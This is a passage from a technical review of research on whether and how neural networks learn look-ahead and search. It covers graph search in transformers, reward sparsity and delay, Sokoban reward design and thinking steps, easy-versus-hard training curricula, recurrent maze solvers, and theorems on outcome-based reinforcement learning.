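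Larger networks did not help either. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a plateau of partial success sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Random starting weights made a large difference, which suggests that the method is hard to find even when the network can represent it. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead. As the size limit rises, the balanced set includes longer look-aheads, but the graphs also have more links to read and more irrelevant nodes.

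Writing intermediate steps lets the network explore one node at a time, but it did not remove the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues tested this with depth-first search, which follows a branch until it ends and then backs up to the last node with an unexplored branch. Three layers were enough to learn the search for every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. Splitting each step into two, first choosing a visited node and then one of its unexplored neighbours, gave similar results.

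*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* reports a more optimistic result, a proof that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through gradual changes to its weights and then apply it to new graphs. The proof assumes an idealised form of training and a carefully arranged set of examples that treats all node labels symmetrically, so it is compatible with the experiments, in which ordinary training often doesn't find the procedure on larger graphs.

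### Opposite remedies

In all three cases, a network failed to learn a method that its design could probably have carried out, so the failures come mainly from training. Because the obstacles differed, Ye and colleagues removed long paths from the training set, whereas Saparov and colleagues added examples with longer look-ahead. These results are compatible when path length is compared with each network's capacity. In the first study, a nine-step path is at the limit for a two-layer network, and training on longer paths only reinforces the shortcut. In the second, six layers could still handle a look-ahead of 20, but the random training set contained too few examples that needed close to that much.

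On star graphs, the network can copy steps even when the path is short, and longer paths mostly add more steps to copy, so path length is not the main problem. Changing what the network sees or predicts during training helps, but filtering the graphs by length would leave the copying shortcut intact.

Long paths may also do less damage when the training graphs contain no cue that can substitute for tracing a path. One could test this by training a two-layer network on Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs, including many that require more look-ahead than two layers can provide. The network might fail on those graphs and still learn to solve the ones with short paths. If so, graphs beyond the network's capacity would be harmful mainly because they reward a shortcut that is already available.

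Neither explanation fits the networks that stalled on large balanced graphs, because Saparov and colleagues had removed the obvious cues and the networks had more than enough layers. The networks also received a correct answer with every example, so networks can fail to learn to look ahead even when rare rewards are not the obstacle.

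## Sparse, delayed and costly rewards

A network trained by reinforcement learning learns only from rewards, whereas Saparov and colleagues' graph networks had correct answers to copy. The experimenter chooses what to reward and when. These choices can make look-ahead more or less worthwhile without changing the puzzle, and they also affect whether the network can learn to look ahead.

### Fewer rewards, later rewards and a cost per step

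Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of all possible moves, across all positions, that earn more than the ordinary reward (usually zero). Rewards are sparse when this share is positive but far below 1.

At the usual Sokoban discount factor of 0.97, a reward keeps 40% of its value after 30 steps and 5% after 100. Guez and colleagues chose this setting because it made training more stable, although it slightly lowered the best scores.

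Suppose a puzzle takes thirty moves and gives 1 point for each of four boxes and 10 for finishing. Removing the points for boxes makes rewards fewer, so an agent that never finishes gets no reward to learn from. If each box's point instead arrives some steps after the push, the agent still earns it, but it is harder to tell which moves were responsible. In the arcade game Space Invaders, as Rajan and colleagues point out, the points for hitting a ship arrive well after the shot, so training may also credit irrelevant moves made in between. Subtracting 0.1 points for every move doesn't change the number or timing of the other rewards, but it penalizes slow or failed attempts.

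With discounting, a delay can also change which choice is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives 10 points immediately and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 200γ⁴, which is more than 10 only if γ is above about 0.47. In another fork, the left branch again gives 10 points, but the right branch gives 50 after one step and takes 50 away after two. The right branch is then worth 50γ − 50γ², so an agent prefers it only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, discounting shrinks the gain too much, and above it, the later loss cancels most of the gain.

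Molinghen and Lenaerts tested the delay of rewards separately from their density. They used a grid game in which agents must cross laser beams that their teammates block. The original game gives no reward for crossing a beam. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and delayed it by zero to four steps. The number of rewards was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner.

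Such a delay should hardly matter by Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, but actual training algorithms can be more sensitive to it. The agents in the laser game used a form of Q-learning, which typically passes information about a reward back one step at a time.

Delay doesn't always have this effect. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained networks to memorise ten symbols and repeat them in reverse order. One standard recurrent network succeeded 91% of the time when it was rewarded immediately for each correct symbol, and 90% when it received the same total reward at the end. A mistake ended the episode in both versions, so even the delayed reward came soon after the last correct symbol.

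### Why density is a poor guide to difficulty

Molinghen and Lenaerts give a case where a task gets harder as its rewards get denser. A 5×5 grid has 101 possible moves, three of which lead to the exit and earn a reward, so its reward density is 3.0%. Blocking four unrewarded moves raises the density to 3/97, or 3.1%. But a player that moved at random reached the exit less often, because it had fewer ways to get there.

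Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the reward in a game with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can learn it by trial and error. The table shows the success rates of two of their recurrent networks.

| Reward | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for reaching the goal | 14% | 16% |
| Also 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 31% | 75% |
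| Also a tiny reward for returning to known squares | 3% | 7% |
| Also a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 0% |

Malegaonkar and colleagues made the rewards for progress and for returning to known squares equally dense, yet one helped a great deal and the other did harm. Neither reward changed the best policy, and neither did a penalty of 1/128 of a point per step off the path. The penalty was small, but the agent sometimes has to leave the path to find out where it goes, and the networks learned to stay on squares already found to be safe until time ran out. A bonus for visiting new places brought RetNet back above 50%.

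A similar penalty caused no such collapse in another game, where the agents had no penalty-free place to stay. Sokoban is more like that game, because every step is penalized until the level is finished. These experiments measured success rates, so they show how the rewards affected learning but not whether any network looked ahead.

### Rewards that need no look-ahead

Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove a theorem under the heading "Dense rewards need no lookahead". The theorem gives two conditions under which an agent plays optimally by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. "Dense" here describes what the reward depends on, not how often it arrives.

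A reward machine is a simple automaton that tracks past events to compute the reward. One condition of the theorem is that every reward machine that reproduces the agent's expected returns also stores enough information to predict the next observation and reward. This condition is easy to satisfy in a puzzle like Sokoban because the current board contains all the relevant information.

The other condition is that no reward shaping would improve the policy of always taking the move with the highest immediate reward. Shaping here means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from position s to position s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each position. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policy is best, but it can change which move has the highest immediate reward.

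In the proof, Φ is the true value of each position under perfect play. The corrected reward is then zero for the best move and negative for any worse one, so an agent that follows it greedily plays perfectly. An agent that greedily follows the original reward does at least as well by the second condition, so it also plays perfectly.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. A maze that gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the exit and −1 for each step in the wrong direction would satisfy it, but the agent doesn't need to look ahead in such a maze because the designer has already worked out the distances to the exit. The theorem also describes only the best policy, and Malegaonkar and colleagues say it does not predict whether training will find that policy.

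*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs the opposite case. At each of several forks, an agent chooses between a good branch and a decoy. Neither branch gives a reward for k steps. On the next step the good branch gives one, the decoy gives none, and the two meet again. An agent that looks k steps ahead can't tell the branches apart and can miss every reward, though it would get about half of them if it broke ties at random. An agent that looks k + 1 steps ahead collects them all. If each reward came one step earlier, looking k steps ahead would be enough, so delay alone can increase the required look-ahead.

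### Sokoban's usual reward

The usual Sokoban reward comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Random moves almost never finish a level, so the agent also earns a point for each box it places on a target. It loses a point when a box leaves its target, so it can't earn points forever by pushing the same box on and off. A penalty for each step encourages quick solutions, and the 10 points for finishing make solving the level always optimal.

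Even so, this reward can favour a bad push early in training. In the corridor level shown earlier, pushing right places one box immediately but blocks the way to the other. The correct solution places its first box on move 7 and its second on move 19, finishing the level. The bad push is one point ahead until move 7. The totals are then equal until move 19, when the correct solution earns 11 points. A player that judged plans only by the points they collect would have to look 19 moves ahead to see that the correct solution is better.

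With a discount factor of 0.97 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the correct solution has a return of about 7.0 and the bad push about 0.7. But an untrained agent seldom gets through all 19 moves. If it starts correctly and then never places a box, its return is about −0.3. The correct start has the higher average return only if the agent then solves the level in more than about 14% of attempts, so training encourages the bad push until the agent reaches that rate.

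Rewarding the agent only for finishing a level would remove this incentive, but the agent would succeed less often and so have less to learn from. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a reward to train language models on very easy Sokoban levels, each with one box and a solution of at most eight moves.

The 2017 design had a penalty of 0.1 per step, the figure that Taufeeque and colleagues report. Guez and colleagues say they follow that design but give the penalty as 0.01, as Bush and colleagues do. The scores of Taufeeque and colleagues' network fit a penalty of 0.1. The network solves nearly all unfiltered levels and earns 10.5 points on average; with a penalty of 0.01, it would average more than 13.

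An agent that places three boxes and then stays stuck until step 120 scores −9 points with the higher step penalty and 1.8 with the lower one. In the corridor example, the correct start becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 11% with the higher penalty, compared with 14% with the lower one, because finishing early avoids a larger penalty.

### Pacing and the price of waiting

The step penalty also applies to time an agent spends thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC had no action for standing still, but it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps, when a wrong push is most likely to ruin the level.

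To test whether the network's plan improved during the circles, they compared each step in a circle with a step taken at the same time in another episode. On hard levels, their probe for the boxes' future directions scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at the matching steps. Its score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points elsewhere. The plan also grew faster, by 2.0 squares per step rather than 1.4. The network therefore tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does so. This may be partly because a poor plan has more room to improve.

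An intervention by Taufeeque and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When the network was about to move in a circle, they held it in place for as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the network then spent at least 30 steps on the same route it had originally taken after the circle. The circle had apparently served mainly to give the network time to think.

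They also retrained the DRC for 800 million steps with an explicit action for waiting. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for a wait was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, depending on the run. The retrained networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, they waited more and circled less, but the total time they spent on both stayed about constant. If the circles had been mistakes, there would be little reason for waits to replace them as the penalty for waiting fell.

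The value of waiting depends on how often it turns a failure into a solution. Suppose an agent solves a level in 30 moves, placing boxes at moves 8, 15, 22 and 30. When it fails, it places only the first two boxes and continues until step 120. Without waiting, it solves 77% of levels, about the same as Taufeeque and colleagues' network on medium levels. The table shows how much reward the agent would lose by waiting six steps at the start, and how much the solve rate would have to rise to make the waits worthwhile.

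| | Step cost 0.01 | Step cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on a solved level, without discounting | 0.06 points | 0.6 points |
| Cost on a solved level, discounted at 0.97 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Rise in solve rate needed, without discounting | 0.4 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| Rise in solve rate needed, discounted at 0.97 | 21 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Without discounting, the DRC's gain of 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps would justify six waits on every medium level. But training maximises the discounted return, and a six-step delay reduces the value of every later reward by 17%. Discounting accounts for most of the return lost by waiting, so the tenfold difference in step penalty hardly changes that loss.

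Waiting on every level would therefore be a mistake, but waiting on difficult ones can help. If the agent would otherwise solve a level only one time in four, the waits are worthwhile when they raise its chances by about 10 percentage points. A network can thus earn more reward by recognising when it needs more time, which Taufeeque and colleagues suspect their network learns to do.

Discounting may also explain why a smaller penalty for waiting didn't increase the total. Halving the penalty per wait from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the discounted loss from six waits only from 1.3 points to 1.0, because the waits still delay later rewards by the same amount.

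In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) study a harder version of this trade-off, in which the game continues while the agent plans. They trained a small network to decide how long a separate planning program should run before each move. In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, Hex and Go, this worked better than any fixed planning time they tried. The DRC has no separate component for deciding how long to plan, and appears to have learned a rough version of this skill from the ordinary Sokoban reward.

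### Varying the distance to a reward

Other controlled studies vary how far away rewards are, but they measure only scores. Samiei and colleagues placed 40 rewards in two clusters on a 25×25 grid. The best discount factor was 0.938 when the rewards in each cluster were close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out. It was also higher when there were fewer rewards.

They describe this as a longer planning horizon, calculated as 1/(1 − γ), which gives 16 and 32 steps. They also call it the effective horizon, a term Laidlaw and colleagues define differently. The 1/(1 − γ) horizon indicates how far away a reward can be and still carry much weight. The agents store a value for each action in each situation and look up the best one, so they don't examine future moves. A higher discount factor can therefore make an agent give more weight to distant rewards without making it look ahead.

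*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) used DeepSea, a standard test in which only one sequence of left and right moves leads to the reward. Luo increased the sequence length from 8 moves to 16 and trained each of four algorithms 15 times at each length. Three algorithms solved the task in most runs up to length 12, while the fourth, PPO, did so only up to length 8.

In a separate test, Luo recorded when each run first found the reward. In 12,000 attempts, a random player would find it about three times on average at length 12, but less than once at length 14. The A2C algorithm found the reward in all 15 runs at length 12 and finished training with a success rate of 89%. At length 14 it found the reward in 12 of the 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero. A rare success may therefore not be enough for the algorithm to learn from.

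Training on distant goals can make nearby ones harder to reach. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) separates the distance of training goals from that of test goals. During testing, a perfect planner broke each long route into shorter stages, so the network only had to reach nearby goals. Networks that had trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching them. The effect was severe for networks trained by imitation and milder for those trained by reinforcement learning.

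### When no reward ever arrives

Longer training may not help an agent that never succeeds. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a model in which a network must choose correctly at every step of an answer. If only a fully correct answer earns a reward, the network learns nothing until it happens to produce one. If each correct step before the first mistake also earns credit, the network can learn the answer one step at a time. With ten two-way choices, random guessing takes an average of 1,024 attempts to earn its first reward when the whole answer must be correct, but only two when correct early steps earn credit. However, someone must identify the correct steps to give this credit.

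Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested methods that try to create denser credit without access to the correct steps. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on star graphs with ten branches of length ten. The model could write out its reasoning before giving a path from the centre to the target, and was rewarded only if the whole path was correct.

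The model never earned a reward, and none of the four training methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried raised its success rate above zero. A model that guessed a branch and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this one must have had trouble following a branch to its end as well as choosing the right one.

The simplest method, Dr. GRPO, generates five answers for each graph and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the five. When all five earn zero, none is above average, so the method reinforces none of them.

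VinePPO assigns credit to individual steps. The model completes the answer three times from the start of each step and three times from its end, and the step's credit is the change in success rate between the two. This can identify a useful step in an answer that later goes wrong, but only if some completions succeed. Here they all failed, so every step got zero credit.

Rewarding Progress uses a different model, the helper, to complete the answers. The usual helper is the original model with four attempts instead of one, and it failed too. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger helpers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the ten-branch graphs. These gave non-zero credit to about 50% and 60% of the steps, but even with such frequent feedback the model didn't learn, and it often ended up repeating the same characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers behaved too differently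 from the model in training, so a step that helped them may have been useless to that model.

The last method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to get at least one correct answer in several attempts, which should encourage variety. But it makes very large corrections when the model nearly always fails, which also led to repetitive text. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

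All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training than Dr. GRPO. Assigning credit to individual steps thus helped once the model sometimes succeeded, but it could not produce the first success.

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training graphs. Half were still the ten-branch graphs, and the other half were easier.

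| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned | Solved the ten-branch graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | To search in a way that also worked on larger graphs | Yes |
| Two branches of length five | To explore only two branches before answering | No |
| Five branches of length two | To look up the target in the list of links | No |

In both unsuccessful mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easier half and none of the harder half. It could solve both kinds of easy graph without the search that the hard ones needed, since two branches take at most two attempts and very short branches don't require the model to follow a path and turn back. On the graphs with five longer branches, it had to follow several paths and return to the centre, as the ten-branch graphs also require.

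A model trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, the weaker of the two special helpers, solved about 65% of the ten-branch graphs. The original model could therefore learn most of the necessary procedure without any reward on the hard task. An equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so the very easy graphs did no lasting damage when the more useful ones were present.

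Prakash and Buvanesh looked for evidence of look-ahead in the model's written reasoning, checking how many branches it explored and whether it turned back, but did not examine its internal activations. They also tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, where they could judge fairly easily which smaller graphs required the same search. They point out that this is often hard to know in advance for other tasks.

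## Training on easy, hard or mixed instances

Prakash and Buvanesh's language model learned to solve ten-branch graphs only after they mixed suitable smaller graphs into its training data. Other researchers have trained networks only on easy instances or only on hard ones, which helps to separate the effects of each.

### Small mazes and more iterations

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on small puzzles and tested them on larger ones. Their networks apply one block of four layers repeatedly with the same weights, much as the DRC reuses its layers at every tick. A network trained with 20 repetitions, or iterations, can therefore run with 25 at test time. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks, which can't be extended after training because every layer has its own weights.

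These networks learned from correct answers rather than from reward. The input was a picture of a maze with its start and target marked, and the network had to output a map of the squares on the shortest path. One wrong square made the whole answer wrong. The training set had 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, and the test set had 10,000 mazes of 13×13. Because walls take up squares, a 9×9 maze has a 5×5 grid of cells, and a 13×13 maze has a 7×7 grid. In another task, the network read a string of 0s and 1s and had to output, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. It trained on strings of 32 digits and was tested on strings of 40 and 44.

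A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 iterations and over 70% in 25. On the longer strings, extra iterations raised accuracy above 90%. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers never got past 53% on strings of 40 digits, so depth alone does not explain these gains. A reused block must make some progress each time. In one maze, the output after four iterations contained two routes from the start, and by the seventh only the correct one was left.

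Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks on the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, with difficulty measured by how often human players failed them. Harder puzzles use the same size board. Extra iterations still helped, but only modestly.

### When more iterations ruin the answer

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) use the term "overthinking" for when a network runs past the number of iterations it trained with and its accuracy peaks and then decays, sometimes to nothing. In one maze, the network had found the solution by its seventh iteration, but a few squares were wrong again by the ninth. Overthinking limits how large a puzzle the network can solve, because larger puzzles need more iterations.

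Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, feeds the original puzzle back into the network at every iteration, so errors that build up in the activations can't erase it. For the second, they run the network for a random number of iterations during training, treat the result as a new starting point, and train only the iterations that follow. The network then can't reliably count iterations, and it has to learn a step that improves whatever partial solution it is given.

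With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes for at most 30 iterations solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. On strings of 512 digits, accuracy rose from 0% to 97%. The maze networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong square.

To test whether the network was following a fixed routine, Bansal and colleagues let it work on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. A network with recall went back to solving the original maze. It evidently keeps correcting its answer against the puzzle, so it can recover from a corrupted plan.

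In a preliminary test, they also trained networks to favour quick answers by penalizing errors more heavily at later iterations. These networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 94% of the 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 mazes. This result fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that time pressure would favour ready-made responses over search, but nobody determined what procedure the networks had learned.

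### Larger is only one kind of harder

Like the training mazes, every maze in these experiments had its start at a dead end and contained no loops, so only one route joined any two squares. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues on mazes that varied in these features as well as in size.

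With 3,000 iterations, the network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. But when the start could be anywhere, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, fell from 100% to 72%. Loops reduced accuracy more, with a steep drop as Knutson and colleagues opened more walls, and extra iterations did not help.

The network's mistakes on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned a simple procedure called dead-end filling. This procedure repeatedly fills in any open square with only one open neighbour, other than the start and the target, until no such square remains. The network's output matched the procedure's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the procedure gives a wrong answer. The two mazes below differ by one square of wall.

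```
###########      ###########
#@  #     #      #@        #
### # # # #      ### # # # #
#     # #E#      #     # #E#
###########      ###########
```

On the left, the procedure fills the pocket at the bottom left and the one next to the exit, and the remaining squares are the solution. On the right, the shortest route runs straight along the top, but the procedure also leaves the detour through the bottom row in its answer, because the detour rejoins that route and so has no dead ends.

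Dead-end filling is a form of look-ahead, because it rejects a branch at a fork after finding that it leads nowhere. However, it never compares two routes that both reach the target, and the training mazes never had a second route. It is also a shortcut by the definition used here, since it relies on the absence of loops. Training on small mazes thus gave the network a procedure that works on mazes of any size, but only if they have no loops. This description is approximate, because true dead-end filling works from any starting square and the network often doesn't.

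Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops. Giving each wall just a 1% chance of being open raised overall accuracy sharply. But the more loops the training mazes had, the worse the networks did on larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any procedure the researchers could identify. Loops make it worthwhile to compare routes, which dead-end filling can't do. They may also make a clean procedure harder for the network to find, since it now has to track route lengths as well as dead ends.

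### Thirty-by-thirty mazes with inconsistent answers

More recent work on repeated blocks trains directly on large mazes. The best-known design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has about seven million weights in its maze version and alternately updates a draft answer and a set of working notes. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) trained it on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 and tested it on 1,000 others of the same size.

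A thousand mazes is a small training set, so TRM's original code adds rotated and mirrored copies of each maze and its solution. Glass and colleagues found that these copies greatly hurt performance. Many of the mazes have several shortest routes, and the program that produced the solutions chose among them by a fixed rule. If that rule prefers right over down, for instance, a clockwise quarter turn changes it to prefer down over left. The network therefore trained on conflicting rules, but the test accepted only the route chosen by the original rule.

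| Training set | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Original mazes only | 84.6% |
| With copies, solutions rotated or mirrored | 11.7% |
| With copies, solutions recomputed by the original rule | 94.5% |

The network may have found many valid shortest routes that the test marked as wrong, so its score of 11.7% doesn't show that 30×30 mazes are too hard for such a small network. Knutson and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting any shortest path.

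The training and test mazes were the same size, so these scores don't measure performance on larger mazes. But they show that a small repeated block can learn from large mazes with more than one route, at least when every training maze has a correct and consistent solution. A simpler version that Glass and colleagues designed did about as well, at 94.2%. This version had trained with up to 16 rounds of updates, but running it for longer improved its accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles, from 91.2% with 16 rounds to 96.7% with 64.

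### Two chains and a reward for the last step

A network that learns from reward has no worked solution to copy, so easy instances play a different role. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, by Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, analyses this with a task involving two separate chains of n nodes each. The network receives the links of both chains in no particular order, then a starting node, and must name the last node of the chain that contains it. It can write any number of nodes along the way, and it stops when it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if that node is the correct one and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the network wrote before it.

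Under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer in a single step. One layer is enough if the transformer can write out intermediate nodes, because it can then follow the links one at a time. Each step is forced, so it doesn't have to search. But it still has to trace the chain before it can choose between the two ends, and in that sense it looks ahead in its written output.

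An instance is easy if the starting node is close to the end of its chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the simplicity mass of a training set at distance s as the share of instances that start within s steps of the end. If a tenth of the instances start within five steps of the end, the simplicity mass at distance 5 is 0.1.

They prove two theorems about this quantity. Suppose that a share c of the training instances start within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order

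n² / (c ε²)

the network steps forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, on instances of any length up to the full chain. Doubling the length of the chains makes this time four times as long, and halving the share of easy instances doubles it. The other theorem covers training sets in which every instance starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Until a time of

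ε² e^(κn)

where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n, the network's output remains within ε of what it was before training. (The distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs.) Training on long instances alone is therefore hopeless in practice once the chains are long.

### Why the long instances teach nothing

The proof starts from the fact that the untrained network treats all nodes alike, so a few probabilities describe its behaviour: how often it writes the next node in the chain, the previous one, or a node in the other chain. After a jump to a distant node, the network is by symmetry equally likely to finish at either end, and its chance of reward is one half whatever steps came before the jump. The reward is therefore linked to stepping forward only in attempts that reach an end without such a jump.

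Suppose the network has a 20% chance of losing its place at each step. If it starts three steps from the end, up to 51% of attempts reach the end without a jump, and the average reward can be as high as 0.76. If it starts 50 steps away, at most one attempt in 70,000 does so, and the average reward is 0.5 to four decimal places. A slightly stronger tendency to step forward therefore raises the reward noticeably from three steps away but hardly at all from 50.

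This distinguishes unusually clearly between the incentive to trace the chain and the difficulty of learning to do so. Tracing the chain raises the chance of a reward from 50% to 100% at every distance, so the incentive is the same for short and long instances. Rewards aren't rare, since a network that jumps at random gets a reward half the time. Networks fail to learn from the long instances only because those rewards are uninformative.

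Training leads to the direct route, although nothing in the reward favours efficiency. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe another network that mostly steps backwards and can move up and down the correct chain for arbitrarily long, yet still finishes at the right end almost every time.

The theorems rest on strong simplifications. The transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention, training changes only the attention weights, and the updates use exact averages instead of samples. The network also starts with a slight preference for stepping forward. The positive theorem also requires that the training set contain no instances of intermediate length, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is probably an artefact of the proof. They dropped most of these assumptions in small experiments. A one-layer network trained on a full range of starting points in chains of 12 nodes solved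 99.3% of test instances. Another, trained only on instances that started within four steps of the end, solved every test instance, including those that needed 11 steps.

### Hard-only and mixed training in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with three billion weights, on a harder version of the chain task. Each problem has 15 variables that can be 0 or 1. Each variable has an equation that either gives its value or defines it in terms of one or two others. The equations are shuffled, and the model must find the value of a particular variable. Difficulty is the length of the longest series of dependencies leading to that variable. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct final answer in the required format.

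The table gives the scores on the hardest problems, whose longest series has 14 steps. The Llama column comes from a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size.

| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 steps only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 steps | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 steps | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answer is always 0 or 1, so a model that guessed on the 1,000 test problems would usually score between 47% and 53%. A score of 52.9% is within that range. Training only on hard problems therefore taught the models almost nothing they could use on the test problems, while models trained only on problems of nine steps or fewer solved nearly all of them.

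The training method compares eight answers to each problem. The model learns nothing if all eight fail, as they did on Prakash and Buvanesh's ten-branch graphs, or if all eight succeed, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out. But with two possible answers, eight guesses are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time, so almost every hard problem produced some correct answers to reinforce. As in the two chains, the correct guesses came from no better reasoning than the wrong ones.

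The mixed sets contained many levels of difficulty and the hard set only one, so variety, rather than easier problems, could have caused the difference in results. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen on three levels at a time. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on a mixture of levels 5, 10 and 15, where 15 is the hardest, and 52.9% after training on a mixture of levels 13, 14 and 15. Both mixtures had the same number of level 15 problems.

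A similar experiment used a much smaller model that had already trained on worked solutions with up to ten arithmetic operations. The model was tested on problems with 20 operations, and a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. It solved 43% after training only on 20-operation problems, compared with 85% after training on a mixture of 10 to 20 operations and 79% on a mixture of 10 to 17. The easy problems were ones the model could nearly solve already, so "easy" has to be judged relative to the model.

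Ran-Milo and colleagues note that models trained only on very easy problems also failed on the hardest ones, although they give no figures. By contrast, the one-layer network learned everything from the last four steps of a chain. Every step in a chain is the same operation, so a short instance contains all there is to learn. In the equations, a variable can depend on two others, and a very short problem may not require the model to work out which equations matter and in what order to solve them. Ran-Milo and colleagues also examined 100 correct solutions to a simpler version with a single series of dependencies. In 98 of them, the model traced the series back from the target and then computed the values forwards.

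Long instances also did no harm in the mixtures. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on graphs beyond a network's capacity reinforced a shortcut. A model that can write as many steps as it needs has no comparable limit at these lengths, and the equations offer no obvious cue that would let it do better than guessing.

### Searching a hidden tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a task that, unlike following a chain, involves choosing between branches. The agent starts at the top of a tree in which every node either has k branches or is a leaf (an end point). One leaf is the goal. The agent knows only which node it has reached, whether that node is the goal, a wrong leaf or neither, and what moves it has already made. It can go down any branch or back up, and it earns a reward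 only at the goal. Taking the same branch from the same node twice ends the episode.

Because of that rule, an agent that leaves part of the tree before fully exploring it can never return, so depth-first search is the only sure way to find the goal. Yang and colleagues show that a small transformer can do this with two attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side). One head finds the branches the agent has already tried at the current node and makes them less likely to be chosen again. The other makes the agent go back up when it reaches a wrong leaf.

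The agent trains on trees with one level of branches until it almost always succeeds, and then on trees with two levels. After the first stage, it can back out of a wrong leaf and try another branch, but its success rate on deeper trees falls by a factor of about k with every extra level because it hasn't learned to leave a node whose branches have all failed. It can't learn this from one-level trees, where the goal is always on one of the branches, but it can from two-level trees, which contain such nodes. After the second stage, the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit L, although the training time the proof allows for this stage grows in proportion to k^L.

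In the proof, only one of the network's four weight matrices is trained in the second stage. Yang and colleagues trained more of the weights in simulations with three branches per node. The agent again learned depth-first search from one-level and two-level trees and could use it on four-level trees.

The agent explores by moving, and it can undo any move by going back up the tree. The same policy would work badly in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. It amounts to look-ahead only if the tree is a workspace, such as written text, where the agent can try a branch without committing to it.

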